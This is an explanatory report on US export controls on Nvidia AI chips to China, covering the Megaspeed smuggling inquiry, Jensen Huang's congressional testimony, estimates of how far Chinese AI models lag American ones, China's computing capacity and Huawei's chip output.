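Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres, has received more attention than any of the people charged, though prosecutors have not announced charges against it. According to the government, the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected a Megaspeed site and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive,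 who is not related to Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The New York Times described a less orderly handling of the case on 9 November 2026, in a report excerpted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had emailed the Commerce investigators to ask about the case, saying that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. Some investigators thought that Kessler's dealings with Nvidia broke government procedure and might taint the case. According to current and former officials, the government quickly moved the case to the Justice Department to protect it.

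Public Trust Tracker, a website that follows investigations of officials, dates the email to August 2025 in *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). It adds details from the same reporting that are more favourable to Kessler. The investigators declined to meet Nvidia and forwarded the emails to him, and within hours he told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Commerce denies that its senior officials interfered in the inquiry or told investigators to share information with Nvidia, according to the Taiwanese news report *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026).

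The joint statement of 17 November was presented as a correction of "inaccurate information" in public reporting, but it did not mention Teter's email or name the reports it disputed. Its dates do not contradict the Times's account. Commerce's investigators stopped work, but the government did not drop the case. In both accounts the Justice Department took it over, and they differ mainly in how they explain the change.

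Singapore was investigating too. It asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help in September 2025 and later said it had received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker. Singapore's home affairs ministry said it had investigated Alice Huang because she was one of the people who controlled Megaspeed. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. It says Huang left in August 2025 and that it has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation.

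The joint statement does not give the number of chips involved or name any Chinese customer, so it does not connect Megaspeed to DeepSeek. A connection would not necessarily involve smuggling, because until November 2026 Chinese companies could generally rent advanced chips in Southeast Asia legally. Megaspeed could therefore have served them without moving any chips to China.

### Cases inside the Commerce Department

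On 3 December 2026, the day Jensen Huang testified in the Senate, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies of impeding investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China. Dozens of these investigations had almost stopped in 2025, according to the passages quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). One former official said that cases "died inside Commerce". Investigators became so frustrated that they began passing cases to the FBI.

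The department defends itself by pointing to its enforcement record. The joint statement cites the 17 defendants and claims that Commerce's fines in export control cases are 18 times as high as under the Biden administration. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that Lutnick also asked senators in April 2026 for more enforcement agents, at a cost of nearly $152 million.

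These figures are inconclusive. The fines cover all export control cases, not just chip cases, and a few large settlements could account for most of the increase. The number of people charged does not show how many cases stalled before reaching a prosecutor. But CBS's sources may have seen only some of the department's work, and officials who lose an internal dispute often have grievances.

If dozens of cases did stall, as alleged, the lack of charges is only weak evidence that DeepSeek's suppliers did nothing wrong. The stalled cases are not evidence of guilt either, since nobody has said that any of them involved DeepSeek.

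The Senate Banking Committee expects to question Lutnick on 17 December and has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). On 6 December Attorney General Todd Blanche said that the Justice Department was not investigating Lutnick (EconoTimes, *Blanche Denies Justice Department Probe Into Lutnick Over Nvidia Export Controls*, 2026). His denial concerned only Lutnick and the Commerce Department, not the Megaspeed investigation, which the Justice Department runs.

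### Jensen Huang's testimony

Two House committees questioned Huang behind closed doors for about 11 hours on 1 December. In his prepared statement, he said he believed Nvidia had complied with the export rules and had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. He also said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any chips to China.

By the end of the interview, Huang had accepted that other buyers had diverted chips to China. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Huang "admitted under oath" that some Nvidia chips had been diverted there (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Huang repeated this in public two days later, telling the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate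 scrutiny over AI and national security*).

In May 2025 Huang had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that Nvidia's systems were too massive to smuggle easily. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him at the hearing of misleading investors and the public. He replied, "It was not a lie," and said he still believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips.

Huang's answers on Megaspeed are hard to rely on. According to the House Republicans' summary, he did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold the company, what checks it had made, or why it had stopped selling. Two days later he told senators that Nvidia had stopped because, during inspections of Megaspeed's data centres, it had sensed that the company was reluctant to show "some of the boxes". He may have refreshed his memory in between, but the reluctance he described also fits poorly with his belief that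 no chips had gone to China. PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026) cites the committees' count of 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know" in the House interview.

Huang's defence depends on what Nvidia knew, so Congress is also examining his personal relationship with Alice Huang, whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. He denies giving her confidential information, and Beijing denies the spying allegation.

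Nvidia's strongest argument is that the government never formally told it to stop selling to Megaspeed. Commerce can do this by putting a company on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, or by sending the seller an "is informed" letter, which says it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. Nvidia says Commerce did neither before Nvidia stopped sales on its own. But by then Commerce had already asked for Nvidia's Megaspeed records, so Nvidia knew investigators were interested. In their March letter on the Super Micro case, published by the Senate Banking Committee, Senators Warren and Jim Banks had written that under Commerce's guidance, "self-blinding" does not protect a company from liability and can count against it.

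Tim Scott, the Senate committee's chairman, has asked the Commerce Department for a list of all the "is informed" letters it has sent since January 2025. The list would show whether officials failed to warn Nvidia or Nvidia ignored a warning. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has already blamed Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner.

Scott did not name DeepSeek in his opening statement at the hearing, according to Hendrix's transcript. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) made Congress's most direct statement this year on DeepSeek's chips in a letter to Lutnick on 28 January. He wrote, as the committee had in April 2025, that DeepSeek "runs on advanced NVIDIA chips restricted from export to China". Those chips could be H800s that were bought lawfully.

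Huang's admission gives limited support to the case against DeepSeek. Nvidia had earlier called reports of Blackwells being smuggled to DeepSeek "far-fetched". It can no longer dismiss server smuggling in general, but Huang did not say who had received the servers.

### Chips sold with licences

On 19 November, the House also released records of the 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips that the Commerce Department had approved for sale to China by May 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced the release. These chips are sometimes described as sold to companies linked to China's military, which is wrong on two counts.

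The records show approvals rather than sales. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". Only some of the approved buyers are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, and the committee named four: Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. Tencent and its subsidiaries had approval for 150,000 chips and Alibaba for 75,000, together about a quarter of the 879,868 approved. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) adds that the Pentagon put some buyers on the list only after Commerce had approved their licences.

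The licences raise a policy question. At the Senate hearing, Warren asked whether Nvidia had accurately described the risk of Chinese military access in its licence applications. Huang defended the company's argument that the Chinese military was unlikely to depend on American technology. Even if Nvidia described the risk inaccurately, a company that received chips under a valid licence is in a very different position from one that bought them from a smuggler.

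DeepSeek is not one of the four companies, and it trained V4 too early to have used licensed H200s. Lutnick told senators on 22 April 2026 that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China and that Beijing had not yet let its companies buy them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand*. DeepSeek released its preview of V4 that same month, after months of training.

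### Why the chips are hard to follow

Nvidia often does not know who will use its chips. It supplies server makers such as Dell and Super Micro, which sell the servers to dealers, data centre operators and cloud companies. Each seller usually deals only with the next buyer and relies on what that buyer says about the end user. In the Singapore case, the servers allegedly passed from their makers to Aperia and then to two more companies, so a false statement at the first sale was enough to hide the rest of the route.

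Sales figures are also a poor guide to where Nvidia's chips end up, because they are based on the customer's billing location. Singapore's government said in February 2025 that products delivered there brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia billed companies in Singapore for far more, but those goods went elsewhere. Nvidia's large revenue from Singapore is therefore not evidence of smuggling, though some of DeepSeek's critics treated it that way in early 2025.

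Inspectors can visit a data centre and count its servers, but they have to know where to look, and the owner may not open every server. Serial numbers help only if nobody has moved them to another machine. Even an accurate count shows only that the chips are in the building, and a customer in Hangzhou could be using them over the network.

Huang told senators that Nvidia had developed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help locate its chips and detect smuggling. One general method of checking a chip's location uses the time it takes to answer a message. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so

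maximum distance in kilometres ≈ 100 × response time in milliseconds

A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometres of it. That range includes much of Malaysia but no part of China. A chip in Inner Mongolia, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least about 45 milliseconds to respond.

The method is better at showing that a chip is outside China than that it is inside. A slow response may come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a congested network. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the location, but only if the chip signs its responses with a secret key that nobody can copy. Otherwise, a machine in Malaysia could respond in place of a chip that had been moved elsewhere. A smuggler can also keep the chip offline, though inspectors could at least use the missing responses to decide which machines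 to ask about first.

Investigators cannot tell from V4's weights whether the Blackwell chips used to develop it were in China. Reliable location records from before its release could have helped answer that question. To link those records to DeepSeek, investigators would also need rental contracts, payment records or the data centre's logs to establish who was using the chips.

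## Whether the controls have slowed Chinese AI

The controls slowed Chinese AI if Chinese developers reached a given level of capability later than they would have without them. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls. What people can measure is the lag between American and Chinese models, which is a different thing:

lag = date a Chinese model reaches a level − date an American model reached it

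slowdown = date a Chinese model reaches a level − date it would have done so without controls

The effect of the controls depends on how far behind Chinese developers would have been without them. Suppose they are eight months behind. If they would otherwise have been five months behind, the controls added three months. If they would have been eight months behind anyway, for lack of money or experience, the controls had no effect on the lag. The controls may even have helped if scarcity led developers to become more efficient. A short lag doesn't prove that the controls failed, since China might have caught up without them.

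The answer also depends on which controls are being assessed. The United States restricts sales of AI chips and, separately, of the machines that make chips. Until November 2026 it let Chinese companies rent advanced chips abroad, and smugglers got other chips past the rules. All the evidence comes from controls with these gaps, so it is a poor guide to what stricter controls would have done.

### How far behind the models are

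The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the American government and is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used CAISI's September 2025 report on DeepSeek to announce that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek's R1, a later version of R1 and V3.1 with four American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). V3.1 did best of the DeepSeek models, but the best American model beat it on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. The summary does not give the gap in months.

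CAISI did so for V4 Pro in May 2026, when it put the model about eight months behind. It used nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It had committed itself to the set before seeing the results, and two of the nine were not public. To combine them, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing, which treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question:

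chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. It reports ability on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent. CAISI then used 35 models to draw trend lines for the best American and Chinese models over time, and measured the distance between the lines. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

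The gap varied widely from test to test. In three mathematics contests, V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent, slightly ahead of Opus 4.6. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another language, it scored 44 percent, compared with 60 percent for Opus 4.6 and 78 percent for GPT-5.5.

DeepSeek estimated in its report on V4 that the model was three to six months behind the frontier. CAISI calculates that the benchmark results DeepSeek published imply a shorter lag, of about two months. CAISI also reran one of DeepSeek's tests, on graduate-level science questions, and got the same result. The disagreement seems to come from the choice of tests rather than from false scores.

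Other analysts have measured how far "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. The best open models are Chinese, so this is a reasonable guide to Chinese AI. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took open models' scores on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and found the first day a public closed model had scored as high. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers cybersecurity, as does one of the findings in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, used eight private and nine public benchmarks.

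| Source | Models and tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro, five fields | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek's V4 report, April 2026 | V4, DeepSeek's own judgement | 3 to 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Best open models, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open models, general index | 4 months on average |
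| Raschka, December 2026 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | about 3 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models, private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models, public tests | 4 to 6 months |

Much of the spread in estimates comes from whether developers could see the tests beforehand. They can train for a public benchmark, either on purpose or because its questions have leaked into their training text. The same open models look about four months further behind on private benchmarks. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, Nathan Lambert also thinks that closed models "tend to be more robust and generally useful" than open ones with similar scores, which favours the longer estimates.

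The measured lag also depends on the date chosen for the comparison. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score at the start of September 2026. Moonshot offered Kimi to paying users on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*) and released the downloadable version on 4 November. The lag was 52 days at launch, 64 when people could download the model, and 93 on 3 December, when Raschka calculated it. Measured this way, the lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, even though Kimi itself has not changed.

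A lag measured in months also depends on how fast American models improve. When they improve faster, a Chinese developer can be just as far behind in ability but fewer months behind. The average gap on Epoch AI's general index in 2026 was 8 points, which the best closed models had covered in about four months, while OpenAI took roughly eight months to improve by a similar amount between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. All these estimates are based on public models, and Raschka points out that the American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones.

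The lag doesn't seem to have grown since early 2025, though it should have if Heim and Huang were right that the controls would take effect as older chips needed replacing. On SemiAnalysis's composite of benchmarks, V3 roughly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release. CAISI puts V4 Pro eight months behind. On Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind at release, and Moonshot's last two large models were 95 and 64 days behind. The British institute's estimate of the lag in cybersecurity fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. However, the LessWrong analysis found that the gap was smallest around R1's release. DeepSeek has stayed about as far behind as it was, and Moonshot may have moved closer.

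### How much computing China has

The gap in computing power is much larger. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia from satellite images. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the size and number of cooling units on a building's roof indicate how much power the computers inside can use. Cottier and Bye found four buildings with enough cooling for AI servers, with a total capacity of 286 megawatts. They assumed that Huawei had filled each one with the chips it was selling four months earlier.

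This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs in the three buildings already running, or about 81,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger therefore has about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye's limits of 36,000 and 141,000 H100-equivalents would put the figure anywhere from 3 to 12 percent. Of the other Chinese sites they examined closely, only two were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

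Comparing the biggest sites overstates the gap between the two countries. The writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), puts the American advantage in computing capacity at about seven to one, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, at nine to one. Liang Wenfeng's figure of a twentieth would make the gap larger.

Chinese chip production would not close the gap. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia. Huawei's newest chip has about a seventh of the computing speed of Nvidia's B300. Epoch AI's fuller count puts Huawei's production for the year at 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million.

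ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report that relays the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote access to foreign data centres at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than Huawei's whole output for the year. The same forecast had remote access reaching 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but it came out a few weeks before the Commerce Department restricted large rentals.

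A shortage on this scale need not stop a Chinese company from training one large model. At 30 percent of peak speed, the rate that Huawei reported for a smaller cluster, Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents would perform

81,000 × 990 trillion × 0.30 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2 × 10^24 FLOP a day

V4 Pro's pre-training, at nearly 10^25 FLOP, would take about five days, and a run ten times as large about seven weeks. The real times would be longer, because breakdowns and communication cause more delay on a cluster of that size, but both runs would still be feasible.

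Meituan's training of LongCat 2.0 on Chinese chips is the best practical evidence that a company can do a training run of DeepSeek's size without Nvidia chips, even if it doesn't specialize in AI. Cunningham estimates that the run was as large as DeepSeek V4 Pro's pre-training, and that 50,000 chips would have finished it in about 34 days.

The company needed more chips because each Chinese chip did only about a fifth of the work of an H800. This leaves a company with fewer chips for experiments and for users, and it spends more on electricity and repairs. The hardware was probably something like Huawei's 910B, which may not be entirely Chinese. Epoch AI reports that a teardown of the 910B's successor, the 910C, found processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea.

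### Delays, prices and rationed service

Heim and Huang expected that if Chinese companies could find the chips for a training run, the shortage would hurt them most in serving users, and it has. When DeepSeek released V4, it blamed a shortage of high-end chips for V4 Pro's limited capacity and expected to cut the price once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems were shipping in volume. In July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computers (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Krywko suggests that giving the model away made practical sense for Moonshot, since others could then run it on their own chips.

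American developers have also had to limit the use of popular models, so unmet demand for Chinese models does not prove that export controls are having an effect. Prices are also inconclusive. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4 Pro, compared with $4.50 for GPT-5.4 mini, the American model CAISI judged most comparable. V4 Pro cost less on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared the two models' costs. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $10, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. A severe shortage would normally push prices up, but the models' efficient designs may have hidden that effect.

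V4 came out late, sixteen months after V3, and may be the strongest case of a delay caused by chips. The final training runs can account for only a few of those months, and 36Kr blamed part of the delay on DeepSeek's move from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's.

The pressure to use Huawei's chips came from Beijing. American law allowed DeepSeek to keep its Hoppers or rent better chips abroad. Beijing had reason to apply that pressure, because Washington had just cut off the H20 without warning and shown that it could stop the supply at any time. A Chinese official planning for the next cut-off would have wanted DeepSeek to learn to use Ascends even if that made its model late. Washington's controls therefore probably caused the delay indirectly, while Beijing decided that it should happen in 2025 and not later. No one has the information to say how many months of the delay each government caused.

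The effects of US and Chinese restrictions are easier to separate in 2026, when Washington approved large sales of H200s and Beijing let in very few. If the report of 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong is right, China was blocking chips with two thirds as much computing power as all those Huawei would make that year. Any resulting shortage at Chinese companies was mainly due to their own government.

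### What V3 and V4 can prove

People cite DeepSeek's two main models as evidence about the controls more often than they cite any of these figures, but neither model is strong evidence.

DeepSeek most likely trained V3 on H800s that reached China before the October 2023 rule took effect, so V3 cannot show that the rule failed. V3 is evidence against the link-speed test in the October 2022 rule, since DeepSeek's engineers worked around the slow links with modest drawbacks. But BIS had dropped that test more than a year before V3 came out.

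The patterns in V4's weights, by contrast, suggest that DeepSeek trained it on Blackwells. If smugglers brought those chips to China, the model is evidence that the controls have gaps, but not that Chinese developers can do without American chips. Buyers and dealers took legal risks to get the Blackwells, and presumably paid more than the normal price, when DeepSeek could have bought Huawei's chips. The same is true if DeepSeek rented the Blackwells abroad, except that the gap was then in the rule and not in its enforcement.

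This helps defenders of the controls less than it may seem. If companies can get around the controls with a lease in Malaysia, the controls may not have slowed V4 at all, however valuable the chips were. Defenders can say that the controls would have worked with fewer gaps, and critics can answer that gaps are to be expected in practice.

### Why the lag is only months

A country with a seventh or a ninth of the computing power ought to be further behind than the benchmarks suggest. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability fourfold a year, which was Dario Amodei's guess. A developer with less computing power then has to wait until the requirement has fallen far enough:

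lag in years = ln(computing disadvantage) ÷ ln(yearly fall in the requirement)

For an eightfold disadvantage, this gives a lag of ln 8 ÷ ln 4, or 1.5 years. If both sides also double the size of their training runs each year, the lag shrinks to one year. Most measured lags are between two and eight months. With the fourfold annual fall alone, a lag of eight months implies a disadvantage of 2.5 to one, and a lag of three months implies only 1.4 to one. In the passage that 4o4-ai quotes, Lambert found it "surprising" that the advantage of closed models had not grown with the difference in computing power.

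Part of the answer is that a Chinese company can put a large share of its chips into one training run, while an American one spreads a larger fleet over research, customers and several models at once. Another part is better methods. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. That limit is about ten times V4 Pro's total and well within the capacity of a site like Horinger.

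Anthropic has long supported chip controls, so Kaplan had no obvious reason to play down the importance of chips. He was discussing a proposal from OpenAI that companies agree on common limits to progress, measured by how well a model predicts text. He also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent if companies use most of their chips to discover better methods rather than to train the final model.

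In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains why it is hard to separate the effects of better methods and more chips. Many improvements help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a mixture-of-experts design cuts the computing needed by 10 percent at 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of four at 10^25 FLOP. A laboratory that could run only small experiments might test such a method and discard it.

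Followers can skip much of the trial and error, as Denain and Wu argued, so a shortage of chips should slow discovery more than imitation. A country with fewer chips could then follow closely without often being first, and China's position in 2026 looks much like that. DeepSeek doesn't fit the pattern perfectly, since it found several of V3's methods itself, but it had High-Flyer's chips to use in that work.

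Distillation shortens the lag in a similar way, and no chip control prevents it. Nobody has shown how many months DeepSeek gains from it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, lists American model outputs, smuggled Nvidia chips and rented Nvidia chips as the reasons Chinese companies had stayed so close. Washington and the American laboratories moved against all three in November 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the lag could grow to nine months as a result. If it does, observers may credit the chip controls with an effect of the crackdown on distillation, because both began in the same month.

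The most serious alternative explanation for the remaining lag is that Chinese labs have less money. Dan Wang notes that American labs earn far more revenue and can pay for many of the world's best engineers, including Chinese ones. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Lambert likewise treats the long-term contest between open and closed models as a question of economics more than ability. Even if Washington had allowed the sale, DeepSeek's entire reported infrastructure spending in 2025 would have bought fewer than 6,000 H100s at $30,000 each.

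By 2026 DeepSeek was no longer short of money. It had raised billions of dollars, and Liang was telling investors, if the leaked transcript is accurate, that the difficulty was finding chips to buy. Even its small budget in 2025 is not clear evidence of a separate shortage of money, since a company has little reason to raise billions for chips that nobody may be allowed to sell it. Talent is also hard to separate from the controls as a cause, because access to much more computing power is one of the attractions that Dan Wang lists for Chinese researchers in America.

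Amazon can buy as many American chips as it can pay for, and its Ergo was the best American open model at the start of December 2026. By Raschka's measure, Ergo was 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far as Moonshot's Kimi. Amazon may simply have put less effort into its model, but it trailed Moonshot even though Moonshot was short of chips, so a difference of a few months between two developers can easily have nothing to do with export controls.

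The controls' effect may grow. Parrack argues that as AI systems take over more of the research, adding chips will be like adding researchers, so a nine-to-one advantage in computing will become an advantage in research speed. This argument is close to Amodei's original case for the controls. The lags measured through 2026 do not yet confirm this forecast.

### Whether the controls helped Huawei

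Export controls could slow Chinese models and still be a mistake if they gave China a chip industry it would not otherwise have had. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argues that the controls coincided with faster Chinese chip production, and that scarcity probably encouraged many of the methods Chinese developers have since published. Companies that cannot rely on Nvidia buy from Huawei instead. Their purchases fund Huawei's next chip, and their engineers find the faults in its software.

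Huawei has made real progress. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It has also compensated for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend 910Cs and performs about 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, almost double the speed of Nvidia's 72-chip rack of the time. SemiAnalysis judged Huawei a generation behind in chips but "arguably a generation ahead" in linking them. SemiAnalysis has also forecast that SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures Huawei's processors, could make tens of millions of them a year if it used all its advanced production lines for them.

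The bottleneck for Chinese AI chips is high-bandwidth memory rather than processors. This memory consists of stacked memory chips, and China makes very little of it. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of the chips Huawei produces in 2026 depend on foreign memory that the company had stockpiled or smuggled. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

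The restrictions on chipmaking machines are the other obstacle. Without the most advanced lithography equipment, which prints the circuits, SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC can for Nvidia's latest chips. Epoch AI does not expect China to produce such equipment itself until after 2030. This has affected Huawei's chips. Each 910C had two large processors, and TSMC reportedly made many of the processors Huawei used. For the Ascend 950, which relies much more on SMIC, Huawei shrank each processor by about 40 percent, probably because large ones too often come out defective. As a result, the 950 is slower at 16-bit arithmetic than the 910C.

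The Council on Foreign Relations concluded that Huawei was falling further behind Nvidia. Even on assumptions the Council considered very generous, Huawei's output would drop from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The forecast for 2026 has held up well, although the Council assumed that Huawei would make half a million more chips than Epoch AI now expects.

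Jensen Huang argues that Washington has protected Huawei from competition. This applies to the controls on chips, which send customers to Huawei, but not to the controls on chipmaking machines, which limit what Huawei can sell. As long as Huawei cannot meet demand, having more customers does not increase the number of chips it makes. Extra Nvidia chips would at first go to companies that now have none, and would take little business from Huawei.

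Huang's case is stronger over a longer period. Steady demand gives Chinese memory makers a reason to build factories, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Software also improves with use, as the Shenzhen team found when it tripled the speed at which Ascends trained V4. Some of this would have happened without the controls. Huawei launched its first Ascend training chip in 2019, three years before the chip rule, and the Chinese government was already paying for a domestic semiconductor industry. Since early 2026 Beijing has also been rejecting Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to license, so Huawei would probably keep its protected market even if the United States dropped the chip controls.
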